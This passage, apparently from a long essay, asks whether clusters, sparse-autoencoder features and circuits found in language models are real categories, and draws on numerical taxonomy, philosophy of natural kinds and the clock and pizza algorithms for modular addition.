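Statisticians also disagree about whether clusters need to be real. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) distinguishes "realist" aims, where a researcher wants to discover structure, from "constructive" aims, where the researcher wants a convenient division. K-means penalizes large distances within a cluster, which suits several constructive aims. Researchers who use it to discover mechanisms have a realist aim, so they need evidence beyond compactness that the groups reflect real structure. *What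 are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) argues that what counts as a true cluster depends on the context and the aim, but allows that reality outside our control seems to force some distinctions on us.

### Numerical taxonomy

Biologists had a similar dispute in the 1950s and 1960s. Robert Sokal, Peter Sneath and other numerical taxonomists thought that classification relied too heavily on specialists' judgment and on speculation about evolution. They proposed to measure as many characters of each organism as possible, weight them equally, compute overall similarity, and let an algorithm form the groups. The average-linkage algorithm that *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits* applied to IOI prompts comes from this research program. Sokal and Charles Michener published it in 1958 in work on classifying bees.

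The groups that numerical taxonomists found often kept changing as they added characters, though they had hoped the groups would stabilize. The larvae and adults of the same set of insect species could yield different classifications, and two similarity measures could yield different trees from the same table of characters. Taxonomists also still had to use judgment in choosing characters, for example when deciding whether a row of bristles was one character or twenty.

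The rival school, cladistics, grew out of the work of the entomologist Willi Hennig (a different Hennig from the statistician). Cladists classify by descent. A crocodile looks more like a lizard than like a bird, but it shares a more recent ancestor with birds, so cladists group it with them. A classification could then be right or wrong about descent, and DNA later provided evidence that did not depend on which characters anatomists chose. Biologists kept using algorithms, but mainly to estimate a tree of descent.

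Clustering attribution scores looks a lot like numerical taxonomy, which uses many measurements and little theory about which of them matter. A realist about the clusters needs something to play the role that common descent plays in biology. For attention heads, it might be their development during training, which is one of Trott's axes. For prompts, it might be how the model's answers change under ablation. Neither is nearly as authoritative a basis for classification as common descent.

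### Features and random seeds

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to offer a way around the problem. If a model's computation had natural units, and SAEs found them, researchers would no longer have to choose which properties to compare. The most ambitious version of this idea, the strong feature hypothesis, holds that everything a model computes consists of operations on directions in activation space, and that each direction has a meaning people can understand. A large enough dictionary of these directions would then describe the model completely.

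Good evidence supports the weaker claim that many properties correspond to directions, but the strong hypothesis is more doubtful. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter that corresponds to nothing in its input, and a model might contain similar intermediate quantities. A model might also obey a rule of chess without having any direction that represents the rule. A bigger dictionary is not always a better description, since a dictionary with one entry for every training example would explain nothing.

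Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs find a unique set of features. They trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed.

Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, using an algorithm that makes the average cosine similarity as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which writes it back. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched encoder or decoder vectors, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42 percent of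 the features met this standard, and 30 percent did in Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Even across nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of just 0.10. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own units.

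The language model was frozen throughout, so this disagreement comes from the SAEs. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was also higher among SAEs with an older type of sparsity penalty (L1) than among TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token.

Realists can reply that the features that do recur are the real ones. The best support for this comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and checked how often each feature in one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of them. Paulo and Belrose found lower figures, but they used a different model, a larger dictionary and a stricter matching rule. About 52 percent of the features in the 2026 study were stable,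 meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs. About 10 percent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 percent.

Removing the stable features harmed reconstruction of the activations and the model's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features. The larger number roughly made up for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Their explanations mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

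As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, although automatically generated explanations could still score well. The recurrence of stable features in the trained model must therefore reflect something that the model's training produced.

The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. To show that SAEs could find the same region but divide it differently each time, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the features in the plane reappeared only about 25 percent of the time. In this example, the SAE imposed its own division on a plane that existed in the data. Gerasimov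 and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

Recurrence across runs is still imperfect evidence that a feature is real, because every run of a method can share the same bias. Only 0.3 percent of the features in one L1 SAE were unstable, but that SAE explained less of the variance in the activations than the main TopK SAEs did (83 percent versus 89 percent). Averages over ordinary text are also weak evidence about whether unstable features matter on rare inputs.

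### Features that are missing or composite

Changing the size of the dictionary raises a different problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where "atomic" means that the units do not break down into smaller ones. They tested completeness by "stitching", or moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A feature that improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations carries information that the SAE lacked, while a feature that worsens it probably duplicates something already there.

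One study compared SAEs of several sizes on GPT-2 Small. In the 1,536-feature SAE, 657 features had no close counterpart in the 768-feature SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. The same was true for each of the next three doublings in SAE size.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a "meta-SAE" on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE described each feature as a combination of about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, was split into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the explanations of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared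 with 20 percent for guessing.

Neither result shows that the features are unreal. Water is a kind although it consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and a list of features can be incomplete without casting doubt on the features it includes. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the parts it found did not fully account for "Einstein".

The more serious worry is that the sparsity penalty can lead SAEs to form composite features. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features could describe any colored shape by using two at once, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine could have a feature for every combination and use only one at a time. The penalty is lower when fewer features are active, so a large SAE may learn "blue square" even if the model never treats it as a unit.

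### The circle of weekdays

Clustering can sometimes undo this kind of fragmentation. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that models represent in two or more dimensions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Days of the week are a natural candidate, since a straight line from Monday to Sunday puts two neighboring days at opposite ends. If a model arranges the days in a circle, an SAE will tend to cover the circle with many features that point in slightly different directions. Those features should be similar enough for a clustering algorithm to group them together.

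Engels and colleagues grouped the features of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity, then reconstructed the model's activations from one cluster at a time. One cluster contained the days of the week, arranged in a circle in the correct order. Another contained the months, and a third contained the years of the twentieth century. The clustering algorithm had no information about the calendar, so the order must have come from the model.

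They also tested whether a model uses such a circle. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, clustering picked out a plane in which the weekdays formed a circle. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", they moved the model's representation of Monday to another day's position on the circle and averaged out the rest of the activation. The model then favored the answer for the new day over the original answer by about 2.0 points. A circle they fitted to layer 8 without using the clusters did slightly better, at 2.6. In layer 6, the circle from clustering still produced a shift of 2.3 points, but the other circle had almost no effect. The cluster therefore supported an inference to a layer that the researchers had not used to find it, as a real kind should.

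This success doesn't justify the same conclusion about the other clusters. Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 by how strongly they appeared to need more than one dimension. The weekday, year and month clusters came 9th, 15th and 28th, and the month cluster fell to 105th under another ranking. Few of the other clusters had an obvious interpretation, and the researchers were unsure why. Having a circle also doesn't mean that a model can use it for arithmetic, since GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 weekday problems correctly.

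The circle may also help explain the results on random seeds. Two SAEs could divide the same circle at different points, so their individual features would not match. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar possibility. If this is common, some clusters of features could be more real than the features in them, although Engels and colleagues did not repeat their clustering with different seeds.

### Many circuits for one behavior

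Circuits raise the same problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards for a mechanistic explanation single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behavior perfectly. On average, each of these had 536 interpretations as a set of logic gates.

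Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for computing XOR on inputs A and B. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. The other checks whether A is true without B, or B without A. They found 159 ways to map these algorithms onto the network that passed a standard causal test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

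The count of 85 probably exaggerates the number of different mechanisms, because adding an idle connection to a circuit makes it count as a new one. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss, since they involve different intermediate steps. But XOR has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves few cases in which rival explanations could differ. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five had the opposite effect, raising the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger in a language model, which is much larger but also performs far more tasks.

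In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues found several circuits for one task in GPT-2. Their method searches for a small set of edges that can perform the task with every other edge set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. For IOI, the first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289. Both ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the distinct edges across the two circuits.

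Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has no single mechanism for a task, and that the alternatives are all active when the model runs normally. Their results support the first claim better than the second. When they removed the first circuit, about 93 percent of the second circuit's edges remained, but accuracy fell to 46 percent, roughly chance, so the second circuit could not simply take over. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. A search over tens of thousands of edges may assemble a circuit that can do the task without showing that the intact model uses it.

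The circuits also have more in common than one would think from the percentages. Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times without the penalty and found 20 edges that appeared in every circuit. That is 0.3 percent of all the edges involved, but each circuit contained about 3 percent of the model's edges, so random selection would almost never put one edge in all 20. With the penalty, 11 edges still appeared in every circuit, and those 11 alone achieved more than 90 percent accuracy.

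Chen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this is the core a realist would hope for. They reduced it to a chain of three edges that runs from the input through the first MLP and one attention head in layer 10 to the output. The chain alone scored 86.7 percent, yet removing any one of its edges from the full model made almost no difference. The researchers who first mapped the IOI circuit found that this head normally works against the correct name. In isolation, the head may just suppress each name according to how often that name appears, which would favor the name that appears once. That would solve most IOI prompts, but it would not be how the intact model solves them.

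Whether the core seemed necessary also depended on how they grouped the prompts. Without the three edges, they could not find a good circuit for IOI as a whole, but they found good circuits for each half when they split the prompts by whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause.

Some of this variety comes from setting too weak a requirement for what counts as a circuit. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to get the answer right with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The stricter requirement raised the lowest overlap between two runs from 6 percent to 34 percent. Overlap also depends on the level of description. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks and found that, in Gemma-2 models, any two shared most of their components, and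 the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. At the level of individual neurons, the average overlap between tasks never exceeded 12 percent. A researcher could use the same models to argue that two tasks have one mechanism or that they have almost nothing in common, depending on the level they chose.

When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in IOI prompts, such as from John and Mary to Alice and Bob, edge attribution patching (EAP) returned different circuits. Rai and colleagues cluster prompts by attribution scores of this kind, so two prompts could land in different clusters because of the names in them, even if the model handles both in the same way.

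## The view that a category is real only relative to a purpose

In Gemma-2 models, the overlap between tasks was high for components but low for neurons. A skeptic can take this as a sign that "having the same mechanism" is an artifact of the level of description. A pluralist would reply that both descriptions are correct and suit different purposes. A researcher choosing which attention heads to study can treat indirect object identification (IOI) and Boolean logic as one case, but an engineer who wants to remove one ability and keep the other probably can't. Philosophers developed this pluralist position mainly in debates about memory, disease and species.

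### Splitting and lumping memory

In the 1950s, surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of a patient's brain to treat life-threatening epilepsy. The patient, known as H.M., could no longer retain new memories of facts or events, but could still learn new skills and remember much of childhood. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, reconstructs the argument that neuroscientists base on such cases:

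1. Memory for facts and events (declarative memory) and memory for skills (procedural memory) can fail independently.
2. Abilities that can fail independently have distinct mechanisms.
3. Each instance of a natural kind has only one mechanism.
4. Declarative and procedural memory are therefore two kinds, and the word "memory" lumps them together.

Craver accepts the conclusion but denies that a kind always has just one mechanism. A mouse contains many independent mechanisms, and biologists still count mice as one kind. A person's two kidneys can fail independently, but they do the same job in the same way, so nobody concludes that there are two kinds of blood filtering. Craver thinks the inference from separate mechanisms to separate kinds works for activities, such as remembering a fact, and only when the activities also differ in their triggers, their roles or their history. Similarly,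 a researcher can ablate either of two induction heads in a model without affecting the other, but that is no reason to put them in different categories.

The claim that independent failure implies distinct mechanisms is also doubtful, particularly for neural networks. Craver cites David Plaut's argument, based on artificial networks, that damage can disrupt two categories of memory independently even when one network supports both.

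Other research on memory supports lumping. *Interpreting Continuism as a Mechanistic Thesis* describes the position that memory and imagination belong to one natural kind because the same cognitive system underlies both. A scientist who studies how the brain constructs scenes might therefore group remembering a birthday party with imagining one, but a court weighing a witness's testimony needs to keep memory and imagination apart.

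### Where one mechanism ends

In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver (2009) generalizes from this kind of case to challenge Boyd's theory that a causal mechanism holds a kind's properties together. He argues that human conventions partly determine which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

A realist who says that two liver cells belong to one kind because the same type of mechanism maintains their properties must also say what makes the two mechanisms the same type. Citing a further mechanism raises the same question again, and citing the same kinds of parts requires an account of those kinds. Changing how much detail we use to describe the mechanisms doesn't settle it either, because a very abstract description hides real differences and a very detailed one makes every mechanism its own kind. *In Response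 to Craver* (2016), an essay on a philosophy blog, compares this to a problem in epistemology, where the process that produced a belief may count as reliable if we describe it as "seeing" but not if we describe it as "seeing at dusk from fifty meters".

The boundary of a mechanism depends on what we want it to explain. The amnesic patient H.M. needed a beating heart to form any memories, but a neuroscientist explaining why he forgot new facts and kept old skills has good reason to leave the heart out of the mechanism.

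Edge attribution patching (EAP) requires the same choice, because an edge's score depends on the counterfactual prompt. Suppose an edge carries information about a sentence's grammar, with an activation of 0.8 and a gradient of 2. If the activation stays at 0.8 when the counterfactual changes only a name, the edge scores zero and is left out of the circuit. If the activation falls to 0.1 when the counterfactual scrambles the grammar, the edge scores (0.8 − 0.1) × 2 = 1.4. Both results are valid, because the first bears on how the model chooses between names and the second on how it recognizes that the sentence calls for a name.

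Once a researcher has chosen the counterfactual, the model's weights determine the score, so the circuit isn't a matter of opinion. Craver describes the role of convention as partial but impossible to eliminate.

### Psychiatric diagnoses

Psychiatrists face the same problem and know much less about the underlying mechanisms. Under the American Psychiatric Association's criteria, patients must have at least five of nine symptoms to be diagnosed with major depression, so two patients can both qualify while sharing only one symptom. These criteria may be reasonable for deciding who needs care but poor for choosing participants for a study of causes.

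Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011), in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, compare four accounts of psychiatric categories. The first, that each category has an essence, suits the chemical elements and some single-gene diseases, but psychiatric disorders have many causes and fuzzy boundaries. The second treats disorders as products of culture, which leaves out physiological mechanisms that patients may share. The third treats diagnoses as practical kinds, which need only be useful. Kendler and colleagues favor the fourth, on which networks of interacting mechanisms hold a disorder's features together. Craver therefore thinks mechanisms are relevant to classification but can't settle it alone.

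A realist can claim more about diseases whose mechanisms are known. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson argues that a disease's pathophysiology (what goes wrong in the body) is the sort of mechanism Boyd's theory requires. It explains why symptoms, biological signs, response to treatment and prognosis tend to occur together. If a mechanism explains all four, clinicians with different purposes will have reason to use the same category. It is less clear whether research on the mind will produce many such categories. *Neuroscientific kinds through the lens of scientific practice* argues that current practice in the neuroscience of cognition is poorly suited to discovering them.

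### Slater's stable property clusters

In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2015) removes mechanisms from the definition of a kind because some kinds don't seem to have them. The charge, spin and mass of an up quark always go together, but perhaps only because of a fundamental law. Two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, look nearly identical although they are reproductively isolated. Slater suggests that similarities like theirs can persist without a mechanism, simply because nothing has disrupted them.

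On this account, properties support inference when they are "cliquishly stable". Slater imagines five friends who always go around together. If you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there as well. You don't need to know why they are friends, and it doesn't matter how long they stay.

More formally, let F be a cluster of properties, and let F₁, F₂ and so on be smaller sets of properties drawn from it. An individual x "has F" if it has a good many of the properties in the cluster. F is cliquishly stable if, for every x and for many of the smaller sets Fᵢ,

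P(x has F | x has Fᵢ) is high, and would remain high under any relevant change in circumstances.

What counts as "relevant" depends on the purpose. Slater borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, in which anthropologists believe that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A. The explanation is that the small band they descend from happened not to carry the allele for type B. With different founders, the generalization might have been false. Someone studying ancient migration could not ignore that possibility, but an emergency doctor can, because the generalization would still hold if the patient had arrived an hour earlier or received a different drug.

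Fields can also differ in how many properties they expect a kind to have, how tightly those properties must cluster, and how high the probability must be, so the same category can be a natural kind for one field and not for another. Slater doesn't think this makes kinds arbitrary. Scientists choose their purposes, but they can be wrong about whether a cluster is stable enough for those purposes.

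Some useful categories may not fit the clique model. Valero discusses an objection from the philosopher Manolo Martínez, who imagines that three of the friends are in a tense love triangle. Seeing one of them tells you little about where the others are, but seeing two together is good evidence that the third is absent. Martínez argues that some categories in genetics work this way, because the effect of one gene can depend on which others are present. Ablation results can have a similar structure. If two heads can each do the same job, removing either one may change little, while removing both destroys the behavior. A method that scores components one at a time could miss that these heads matter.

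### Dupré and Hacking

The philosopher John Dupré combines pluralism with realism. Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, quotes his thesis that there are "countless legitimate, objectively grounded ways of classifying objects in the world", which often cut across one another. For example, timber merchants sell wood from several botanical genera as cedar because it is fragrant and resists rot, while a botanist would separate the trees by descent. Both classifications rest on facts about trees, and neither the merchant nor the botanist would gain by switching to the other's.

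Wilson is more hopeful than Dupré that biologists will converge on a single conception of species. In a reply also titled *Promiscuous Realism*, Dupré (1996) concedes that convergence is possible but argues that the evidence against it is stronger than Wilson allows.

Ian Hacking doubted that the term "natural kind" was still worth defending. In *Natural Kinds: Rosy Dawn, Scholastic Twilight* (2007), he traces the idea to Victorian England and argues that the tradition has since fallen into disarray. He bases this argument more on the number of incompatible theories than on objections to particular ones. He could still allow that some classifications are more natural than others, while denying that the natural ones form a useful class.

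If Hacking is right, asking whether a mechanism cluster is a natural kind may start a dispute about words. Boyd, Khalidi and Slater could agree on every fact about a cluster of prompts and still disagree about whether to call it a natural kind. Researchers can avoid the dispute by asking which findings about the cluster carry over to which new cases. The researchers who trained the parentheses models took a similarly instrumental approach when they asked whether internal structure predicts behavior on new data.

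### One set of inputs, three categories

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply a similar idea to AI models. They hold that a model contains robust patterns that help produce its behavior, and that an investigator's goals determine which of these patterns are worth identifying.

One of their examples is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Researchers found that CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. They also found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Suppose CLIP recognizes phones mainly through these neurons. The table shows how four images would then fall into different categories for three purposes.

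| Image | Predicting outputs: does the answer match a written label? | Editing weights: would weakening the phone neurons affect the answer? | Detecting failures: is the answer wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, no label | no | no | no |
| Apple labeled "phone" | yes | yes | yes |
| Phone, no label | no | yes | no |
| Phone labeled "phone" | yes | yes | no |

Someone predicting CLIP's answers would group the two labeled images, because the label is enough to predict both answers. An engineer planning to weaken the phone neurons has to add the unlabeled phone to that group, or the edit might stop CLIP from recognizing ordinary phones. A monitor for failures should flag only the labeled apple.

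Slater's notion of relevance explains why the categories differ. For predicting the outputs of a finished model, the relevant changes are changes to the input. Editing changes the weights, so a cluster that is stable across inputs can still break under editing. The merged circuit for addition and entity binding is a partial example in a language model. It preserved both behaviors fairly well, but most of its edges belonged only to entity binding, so it would be a poor guide to which edges to change to alter addition. Researchers do not seem to have clustered one set of inputs for all three purposes and compared the results, so it is unclear how often the groups would differ.

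In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network contains a single ideal explanation of its own behavior on a given distribution of inputs, which sounds incompatible with pluralism. They count a researcher's explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer, so matching the outputs is not enough.

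A pluralist can accept most of this. Even if there is one correct account of how CLIP processes each of the four images, that account does not determine how to group the images. The explanation is also relative to a distribution of inputs, which somebody has to choose.

### The objection from unknown causes

A category that holds on every input examined so far can still fail on new ones, and people who don't know why it holds may not foresee the failure. In the nineteenth century, for example, the British navy knew that citrus juice prevented scurvy but not that vitamin C was the reason. It replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, which were just as sour but contained much less of the vitamin. Most voyages were short enough by then that few people noticed, but scurvy broke out on an Arctic expedition in 1875. In *Scurvy and the Ontology of Natural Kinds*, Magnus (2023) uses this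 history to argue that treating such categories as mere clusters of properties is too shallow, but also rejects reducing them to fundamental properties.

In *Can the Epistemic Value of Natural Kinds Be Explained Independently of Their Metaphysics?*, Kendig and Grey (2019) raise this kind of objection against Slater. To judge whether a cluster is stable, we have to decide which changes are relevant, and that depends on what we think holds the cluster together. A naval doctor who believed that acidity prevented scurvy would have seen no reason to test limes separately.

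People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a stable cluster. The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of specialized animals without a shared nervous system. Kendig and Grey argue that someone who assumed the man o' war was unified in the same way as a jellyfish would wrongly deny that the colony's properties form a kind.

Their lichen example is less convincing. Biologists long thought that a lichen consisted of one fungus and one photosynthetic partner, then found that some lichens depend on a third organism. Kendig and Grey count this as an error about stability, but the lichens' properties had occurred together all along. The biologists were wrong about why they did, which would matter mainly to someone trying to grow a lichen from two partners.

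The objection applies to mechanism clusters. A researcher who didn't suspect that position mattered could have tested Rai and colleagues' box circuit on thousands of first-object prompts and grown steadily more confident in it before seeing it fail on eighth-object prompts.

Slater can reply that such a cluster was never stable in the required sense, because stability concerns what would happen under relevant changes, including untried ones. This protects the definition, but it doesn't help a researcher decide today whether to rely on the cluster.

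Slater's better answer is that knowing the mechanism does not remove the problem. His example is a thermostat that keeps a guest room at a steady temperature. The thermostat can short out, so it explains the steady temperature only if something also explains why it keeps running. A robot could restart it, but the robot might fail too. At some point we have to rely on a stability that we can't explain further. Slater adds that discovering a mechanism can still be good evidence that a cluster is stable, even if mechanisms are not part of what makes it a kind.

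This answer successfully defends the definition, but Kendig and Grey are right about practice. They accept that once we know a category is stable, we can use it without mentioning its cause. When we don't yet know whether it is stable, we can use a theory of the cause to decide which tests to run.

Part of this is easier in neural networks than in biology. Researchers can run a model on millions of inputs and ablate any component, so they can check many possible failures directly, much as dissecting a whale would show whether it has gills. But they can only check the failures they think of or happen to sample. Knowing the mechanism, as we do for induction heads, is therefore most valuable for rare and adversarial inputs.

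### How pluralism differs from realism and skepticism

Pluralists agree with realists that a useful category depends on facts about the model, and that a researcher can be wrong about them. But they deny that those facts determine one correct set of categories, and followers of Slater also deny that a kind needs a common cause. Pluralists agree with skeptics that the measure, the level of description and the number of clusters are partly our choice. They don't infer that the resulting groups are artifacts, since a group chosen for a purpose can still support true predictions about new members.

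If two sound methods sorted the same prompts into different clusters, a realist would conclude that at least one method had missed the real division, while a skeptic would doubt that either had found anything. A pluralist would ask what each clustering was for, then test whether it served that purpose on new prompts.

Pluralism can become too easy to defend, because almost any cluster is useful for something. A cluster of prompts that doesn't predict a model's errors might still predict sentence length, and its defender could then claim that predicting sentence length was the purpose. Researchers can prevent this by stating the purpose before they look at the clusters.

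Slater also allows that some categories depend on purposes less than others. Electrons may be a kind that any science would find useful as long as it aimed to understand the natural world, however its other aims changed. The equivalent for a language model would be a category that researchers arrived at whether they wanted to predict outputs, edit weights or detect failures. Induction heads are a plausible candidate, because knowing what they copy is useful for all three.

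## When two mechanisms count as the same: modular addition

Researchers can't easily settle whether two language models share a mechanism, because nobody has a complete account of how either model works. Networks trained on modular addition are far simpler. Researchers can test them on every possible input and trace most of what happens inside them, but have still disagreed about how many kinds of mechanism these networks learn. They face the same choice between lumping and splitting that Craver describes in memory research, except that both sides can examine the same networks.

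In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Most of the experiments use the modulus 59, so 40 + 30 gives 70 − 59 = 11. The network receives two numbers, a and b, between 0 and 58, and scores each possible answer c. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs.

### Two ways to add on a circle

The network first converts each number into an embedding, a list of values that it learns in training. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks whose embeddings form circles. On each circle, the number t has the position

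E_t = (cos wt, sin wt), where w = 2πk/59.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. Neighboring numbers are 6.1 degrees apart when k = 1 and 104 degrees apart when k = 17.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier described an algorithm for such circles, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. It adds the angles of a and b, which requires multiplying their coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
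sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The score for an answer c is then cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

Zhong and colleagues found a second algorithm, the pizza, which averages the two embeddings instead of multiplying them:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

This average lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. Its direction is either half the angle of a + b or exactly opposite. Doubling the direction gives the right angle in both cases, because twice 180 degrees is a full turn. A network can do the doubling approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ordinary artificial neurons can compute absolute values easily. The score for c is about

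|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The table shows the calculation for two sums that equal 11, using k = 1.

| | 40 + 30 | 20 + 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles of the two inputs | 244° and 183° | 122° and 305° |
| Clock: point at the summed angle | (0.39, 0.92) | (0.39, 0.92) |
| Pizza: average of the two points | (−0.72, −0.48) | (0.02, 0.01) |
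| Clock's score for 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza's score for 11 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

For 40 + 30, the average points in the direction 213.6°. Doubling that gives 427.1°, or 67.1° after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle of 11 on the circle. For 20 + 50, the inputs are almost opposite each other, so their average is close to the center and the pizza's signal is very weak.

Neither algorithm works well with one circle. When k = 1, the clock gives the wrong answer, 12, a score of 0.99, barely below the score for the correct answer, 11. When k = 17, the score for 12 is −0.24. Networks therefore learn several circles and add up the scores. This also helps the pizza algorithm when two inputs are opposite on one circle but not on another.

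### The case for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared two small transformers. One had ordinary attention, which learns how much weight to give each input, and the other had fixed attention, which always weights both inputs equally. The researchers used two measures to tell the transformers' algorithms apart.

Gradient symmetricity compares how the score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. A pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses are identical and the measure is 1. In a clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the responses usually differ. The measure was 0.99 for the fixed-attention network and 0.33 for the learned-attention network.

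Distance irrelevance is the average standard deviation of the correct answers' scores among input pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by their standard deviation among all pairs. A low value means the difference explains most of the variation in scores, as expected from the pizza algorithm's extra factor. The value was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the learned-attention network.

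When all but one circle was removed from each network, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. This is good evidence that the two networks differ, because it shows how each one fails when damaged.

Fitting formulas to the scores also favored the pizza algorithm. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. The 75 percent should not count as partial support for the clock, because the two algorithms' outputs are similar enough that either formula will fit the other's scores fairly well. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial scores from a pizza formula and found that clock-type formulas still explained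 81 percent of the variance.

When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of learned attention from none to full, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed more attention to switch. But architecture did not determine the algorithm, since both measures classified a very wide network with full attention as a pizza.

The division also left out most of the networks. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or in three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyze in detail.

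### One algorithm at a higher level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one algorithm, much as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures. They base the algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90, because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1. The only such number with remainders 3 and 10 is 10.

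The theorem doesn't directly help when the modulus is 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. On a circle with k = 17, numbers 7 apart are almost in the same place, because 7 × 17 = 119 is one more than a multiple of 59. A neuron that responds strongly to 10 might therefore respond nearly as strongly to 3 and 17. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. An exact coset here is a set of numbers with the same remainder. Each neuron narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and neurons with other frequencies narrow it further until one answer stands out.

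They proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs without attention, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. They also replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of up to four layers, often with no loss of accuracy. This is a stronger test than fitting the output, because the network has to keep working with the replacements.

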